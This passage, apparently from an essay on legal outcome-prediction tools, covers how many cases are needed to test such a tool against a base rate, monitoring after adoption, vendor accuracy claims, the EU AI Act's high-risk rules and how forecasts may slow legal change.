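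A claim about how foreseeable decisions are needs to be tested on later cases. Stiglitz found that criminal procedure was the hardest area for his model, which got 82% of all cases right but would have got 87% right without the criminal procedure cases. He suggests that judges may have more discretion in that area, or that criminal defendants have unusual reasons to litigate. The finding comes from one term and would need to hold in several more before a legislature changed any rules because of it.

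A lawyer advising a client has the client's account, the correspondence, perhaps the other side's pleadings and, on appeal, the lower court's ruling. A bad forecast harms the client most. The evidence for a prediction tool should include a test in the same court, on documents from the same stage, in which the tool clearly beat the base rate. The evidence doesn't have to be overwhelming, because the lawyer can often use the file to correct the tool.

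People without a lawyer cannot make that correction. ADELE, an academic project, has a website where anyone can enter a claim about value added tax in Italy or Bulgaria and receive a prediction. According to Medvedeva and McBride, its developers neither trained nor tested the system on claims written by users. Medvedeva and McBride consider an explanation grounded in law essential for users without a lawyer. They consider it desirable but not essential for lawyers, who should supply their own explanation.

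Predictions for settlement talks and litigation funding often rely on less information, since the parties may have only a complaint and the names of the people involved. A funder with a thousand claims can offset errors on individual claims, unlike a claimant who settles a single claim for too little, but both need calibrated probabilities. Suppose a funder spends £100,000 on each claim and receives £160,000 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it breaks even when 62.5% succeed. If a tool gives a group of claims a 70% chance, the funder expects to make £12,000 on each. If only 60% succeed, it loses an average of £4,000 on each. The funder therefore needs past forecasts with known outcomes at the probabilities it uses for pricing.

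A tool for judges would have to make its forecast from the parties' submissions, before the ruling. If a judge trusts a wrong forecast, the party who loses because of it is harmed by a tool they did not choose. Bex and Prakken object that a test score reveals little about the case at hand, which makes forecasting accuracy the wrong evidence for this use. A court would need to know whether judges decide better with the tool than without it. It could assign the tool to some cases at random, then compare how many rulings survive appeal and how independent lawyers rate the reasoning.

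The court should also compare error rates between groups of people. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, recall a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The system was about 65% accurate overall, and its false positive rate was twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

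Automating the decision removes the judge who might notice a mistake and repeats the mistake in every similar case. No level of forecasting accuracy would justify this, because a litigant is entitled to legal reasons, and the way judges usually decide is not a legal reason. The evidence would have to show that the decisions are legally correct, that the losing party can understand and challenge them, and that a human judge hears any appeal. Undisputed debts are the most plausible candidates for automation, but even there the court should measure how many debtors who failed to respond had a good defence.

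### A checklist and a warning

Medvedeva and McBride end their survey with a checklist for developers. The right-hand column applies it to an imaginary tool for a litigation funder:

| Heading | What the developer should do | The funder's tool |
|---|---|---|
| End-user | Establish who will use the system | Analysts choosing which claims to fund |
| System application | Define its purpose and the stage at which people will use it | Pricing claims before anyone files them |
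| Data evaluation | Check that the test set mirrors what the user has at that stage | The claimant's papers, with no defence and no judgment |
| Explainability | Decide whether predictions need explanations, and of what kind | Enough to find errors, with legal reasons left to the funder's lawyers |
| Ethical considerations | Identify benefits and harms to individuals, the law and society | Good claims turned away, and novel claims that nobody funds |

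They add that the most dependable test is to gather documents from pending cases, make the predictions and wait for the courts to rule.

Kapoor and colleagues start with how easily anyone can check a tool's answers. They ask whether a task has a clear correct answer and whether the system can observe the information that determines it. Sorting requests for legal help by area of law largely meets both conditions. Predicting a court's decision largely fails the second, because the documents may leave out much of the context and the result may depend on who is judging.

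They recommend that legal experts help design evaluations, that researchers study how people use the tools in ordinary work, and that companies tell users about the tools' limits. In an earlier draft, *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (2023), they also asked AI companies to publish reports on how people use their models. They prefer narrow tools, such as one at the US Social Security Administration that flags a draft denial of benefits if it fails to address one of the applicant's medical claims. The tool needs only the claim and the draft, and a person can check the flag by reading both.

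Medvedeva and McBride agree with Kapoor and colleagues that judges should not rely on outcome predictions to decide cases. Medvedeva and McBride think a prediction tool for lawyers or litigants could be worthwhile if its developer used the right data, and they offer a checklist for building one. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the right data would be enough. They would let attorneys use a well-tested system to find common errors in briefs, with attorneys free to ignore its suggestions.

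Kapoor and colleagues also pay more attention to what happens after a tool is sold. They complain that vendors promise full automation and, when a tool performs badly, point to fine print saying it should not be used on its own. The checklist has no item for rechecking a tool once people are using it. Neither paper specifies how many cases a test needs.

### Why 75% against 66% takes about 206 cases

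Suppose a tool is right 75% of the time in a court where always guessing the more common outcome is right 66% of the time. Researchers usually plan a test with 5% significance and 80% power. The 5% significance level means that a tool only as accurate as this guess will appear to differ from it one time in twenty. The 80% power means that if the tool really is 75% accurate, the test will show it to be more accurate than the guess four times in five.

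A score on *n* cases varies by chance, typically by √(p(1 − p)/n), which is called the standard error. That is 0.474/√n at 66% accuracy and 0.433/√n at 75%. For 5% significance, the pass mark must be 1.96 standard errors above 66%. For 80% power, it must be 0.84 standard errors below 75%. The test is just large enough when the two pass marks are the same:

0.66 + 1.96 × 0.474/√n = 0.75 − 0.84 × 0.433/√n

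√n = (1.96 × 0.474 + 0.84 × 0.433) ÷ 0.09 ≈ 14.36

n ≈ 206

The tool would then pass if it got at least 150 of the 206 cases right. At 56 cases a term, the number in Stiglitz's test, collecting 206 cases takes more than three and a half Supreme Court terms. In that time a justice may leave or the Court may overrule a precedent, and the early results would then describe a Court with different members or different law. If the test lasted only one term, a tool that is right 75% of the time would have only about a one-in-four chance of passing.

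The calculation treats the base rate as known and fixed. Comparing the tool case by case with always guessing "reverse" can require fewer cases if the two rarely disagree. Stiglitz's model departed from "reverse" in nine of 56 cases and was right in seven of those nine. If that pattern continued, a paired test would need about 156 cases, which is still nearly three terms.

Halving a model's advantage over its baseline roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to confirm it. Katz and colleagues' model beat its baseline by 2.7 points, and by the same formula it would take about 2,300 cases to confirm that, or 29 years at 80 decisions a year. They had two centuries of data, but 29 years is too long to wait to test a new product. The funder in the earlier example would need about 172 resolved claims, each with a stated 70% chance of success, to detect that the true success rate was 60%.

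A small court may never provide enough cases. One that decides 30 relevant appeals a year would take almost seven years to decide 206. A test on 50 decisions could reliably confirm a tool only if its true accuracy was about 84% or more. A lawyer in such a court may do better to start from the base rate and adjust it after reading the file.

Combining several courts gives more cases, but the average can hide a court in which the tool fails. Kapoor and colleagues cite the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates defendants' risk of reoffending and was built on 1.5 million cases from across the United States. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was a tenth of the rate in those data. Developers who pool courts should report each court's results separately, even if the figures are imprecise.

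### Monitoring after adoption

A tool that passes its test can still get worse, as the drift results showed. Users can detect this if they record every forecast before the ruling, with its date, probability, model version and input documents. They should add the outcome when it arrives, without changing the original entry. Stiglitz's public log of live forecasts is similar.

The user should also decide in advance on a rule for rechecking the tool. For a tool that passed at 75%, a firm might review each batch of 50 rulings and stop using the tool if it got 31 or fewer right. A tool that was still 75% accurate would score that low in about 3% of batches, and one whose accuracy had dropped to 60% would do so in about two thirds. Smaller drops would take several batches to notice, so the firm should also keep a running total.

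Settlements can distort these checks. Suppose a tool makes 100 confident forecasts that are right 90% of the time and 100 uncertain ones that are right 60% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If 80 of the confident cases settle, because both sides can see who will win, and 20 of the uncertain ones do, the courts decide 20 confident cases and 80 uncertain ones. The tool gets 18 + 48 = 66 of those 100 right. Its accuracy within each group hasn't changed, but in the log it looks no better than always guessing the same outcome. Users should therefore compare results within each probability band.

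Showing judges a tool's forecasts can inflate its measured accuracy. If a tool would be right 75% of the time when judges did not see its forecasts, and seeing them led judges to switch to the predicted outcome in a fifth of the cases where they would have disagreed, its measured accuracy would rise to 80% even though its forecasts were no better. A court can measure the tool properly only in cases where the judge did not see the forecast.

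Use of a tool should stop when a new statute, an overruled precedent or a new judge on a small court gives good reason to expect errors. Waiting for scores on 50 rulings would leave clients to discover those errors. The suspension can be limited to the affected cases. A new limitation period affects only the claims subject to it, and a new judge on a 40-judge trial court affects only that judge's cases, but one retirement from a nine-member court that sits together affects every case. Use could resume once the tool has made unseen forecasts for a set number of decisions under the new conditions and passed again.

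### What vendors have shown

Pre/Dicta, a New York company, makes the most specific public claim, having advertised "verified 86% accuracy" for its software. LawNext's *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022) reported on the launch, when the software covered only motions to dismiss (requests to end a lawsuit at an early stage) in US federal courts. The software uses court records and biographical facts about judges, such as their education, net worth and political affiliation, but the founder declined to reveal the full list of factors. According to Law Disrupted's *Extraordinary AI Technology Predicts Outcome of Motions with 85% Accuracy*, it makes the prediction without knowing the claims or the legal arguments.

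LawNext's *Litigation Prediction Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Into New Motion Types and Case Timelines* (2023) noted that for four added types of motion, including summary judgment, the company modelled outcomes from data on judges, cases and courts rather than predicting them as it did for motions to dismiss. LawNext's *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025) reported that by August 2025 the platform also gave the chances of an appeal and of a reversal from the day of filing. The company said it had trained its models on 15 million federal cases and that insurers, law firms and mediators were using the platform. The 85% figure still referred to motions to dismiss.

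Neither the launch report nor the 2025 one gives a test set, a base rate or an independent check, and the 85% accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a base rate. The company's founder gave the example of a judge who denies motions to dismiss in 99% of securities cases, for whom always guessing "denied" would be right 99% of the time. He also said that accuracy drops by only three points for brand-new judges, because the software matches them with similar ones. The small drop could mean that the matching works well, or that most of the accuracy comes from patterns unrelated to the individual judge.

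Published tests on documents from before the ruling have much lower scores. Medvedeva and McBride's survey includes scores of 61% for motions in civil lawsuits and 67% for class actions. Those studies used different cases, with complaints as input, so they don't refute Pre/Dicta's claim, but they are a reason to ask for proof. Researchers have also published their methods for rulings on summary judgment. *Does Lawyering Matter?*, by Tippett and colleagues, used the briefs in 444 federal employment cases and tested features such as their length, their citations and words like "obviously".

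If the claim were true, the company could prove it easily. By the formula above, about 42 motions would be enough to distinguish 85% accuracy from a base rate of 66%, and about 132 would be enough for a base rate of 75%. The company could give a third party its forecasts for a few hundred pending motions. In the case shown at the launch, the software forecast a ruling in 299 days, so most of the results should arrive within a year or so.

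Another feature lets users change the law firm in a case and see how the forecast changes, for example to choose counsel. This use needs a different kind of evidence because a firm's record may reflect the cases it accepts. Firms choose their clients, and clients with strong cases and large budgets can hire the best-known firms. A tool could therefore forecast outcomes accurately and still give bad advice about whom to hire.

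Lex Machina, owned by LexisNexis, and Trellis sell litigation analytics. Such products mostly report how judges have ruled on past motions, which anyone can check against court records. But Stiglitz quotes Lex Machina's marketing as also offering to help users "predict outcomes", and Trellis promises "actionable judicial analytics". Neither claim comes with an accuracy figure to test. Davidson (2026) reported in *Survey* in July that legal analytics had become the norm among law firms. Wide use shows that lawyers find the products convenient or fear being without them, but it is little evidence of how accurate the forecasts are.

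### Legal limits in late 2026

France's 2019 ban on profiling judges, which still applied to Zambrano's study in 2025, also protects court clerks. It does not forbid predicting outcomes from the facts of a case or the court's past decisions, but a product like Pre/Dicta, built on the biographies of named judges, would almost certainly be illegal there. The ban makes monitoring harder because a user could not safely publish a tool's accuracy for each judge.

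The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems for courts as high-risk and requires safeguards such as human oversight for them. The category covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk systems, including one that drafts decisions in small claims and one that finds similar past cases and suggests a decision based on their outcomes. The second comes close to judgment prediction. A system that only sorts incoming claims by type can fall outside the category, but not if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible.

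The high-risk category does not cover a forecasting tool intended only for lawyers, insurers or funders. Mediation is less clear, because under Recital 61 of the Act, systems for alternative dispute resolution bodies also count as high-risk when the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties. Under the same recital, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", which excludes a fully automated judgment.

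These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). The new date for this category is 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had been published. It covers quality management, so a court cannot use it to determine how accurate a prediction has to be.

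Oversight may be the hardest duty to meet. *Judges-in-the-loop* examines the likely arrangement, in which the judges who use a system also oversee it and decide each time whether to override it. This would work only if judges are willing to disagree with the system.

### How predictions may change the law

Stiglitz accepts that better predictions would have real benefits. Someone with a hopeless claim could learn this before spending money on it. More settlements would leave judges more time for difficult disputes. The federal appeals court in Washington acted on this reasoning when it began naming its panels of judges earlier, partly in the hope that more parties would settle. Forecasts could also help people obey the law, because some break it without knowing what it requires. A small business unsure whether its contract terms are lawful could ask a tool instead of waiting to be sued.

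He worries most that people would rely too heavily on models trained on past decisions. In the early 1950s a model would probably have predicted that the plaintiffs in *Brown v. Board of Education* would lose, because the Supreme Court had repeatedly declined to reconsider "separate but equal" schools. Even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that a majority of the justices would overrule the precedent. If everyone had followed the forecast, the Court would have had no case in which to change the law.

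*Brown* went ahead despite those doubts, and Stiglitz concludes that predictions would slow legal change without stopping it. The effect would depend on who is suing. A campaign group that wants a new rule may accept a 10% chance of winning because a victory would help thousands of people, while a funder who wants a return will refuse the same case. Predictions would therefore slow change mostly in ordinary commercial and personal claims, where courts adjust the law through small distinctions. Stiglitz thinks most legal development happens this way.

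Settled cases also produce no published reasons. Stiglitz cites a finding by Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler that state courts were deciding fewer cases about electronic consumer contracts, which left that area of law less developed. Prediction tools did not cause that decline, so it shows what can happen when disputes leave the courts but is not evidence that forecasts have this effect. If models lost accuracy for lack of new rulings, parties would disagree more often and more cases would reach judgment, so the process might partly correct itself. Stiglitz warns that the resulting balance need not be healthy.

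Judges may defer to predictions too. In March 2026 Chief Justice John Roberts said that ruling against a confident algorithmic forecast might take "a great deal of courage". A judge who overrides the forecast and turns out to be wrong would have to explain why, whereas following it lets the judge share the blame. If many judges deferred, past patterns of decisions would persist because the model had learned them. Medvedeva and McBride also fear that judges would lose skill and lawyers would plan cases around factors other than the legal merits.

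Stiglitz proposes that courts control how predictable they are through the information they release. They could name the panel later, leave opinions unsigned or, as the Court of Justice of the European Union does, publish no dissents. Naming panels later would be easy and would change little else. Unsigned opinions and hidden dissents would make individual judges harder to hold to account, and Stiglitz acknowledges that such changes could affect the decisions themselves. Withholding information would not keep judges from deferring to forecasts, since a judge can defer to an inaccurate forecast as easily as to an accurate one.
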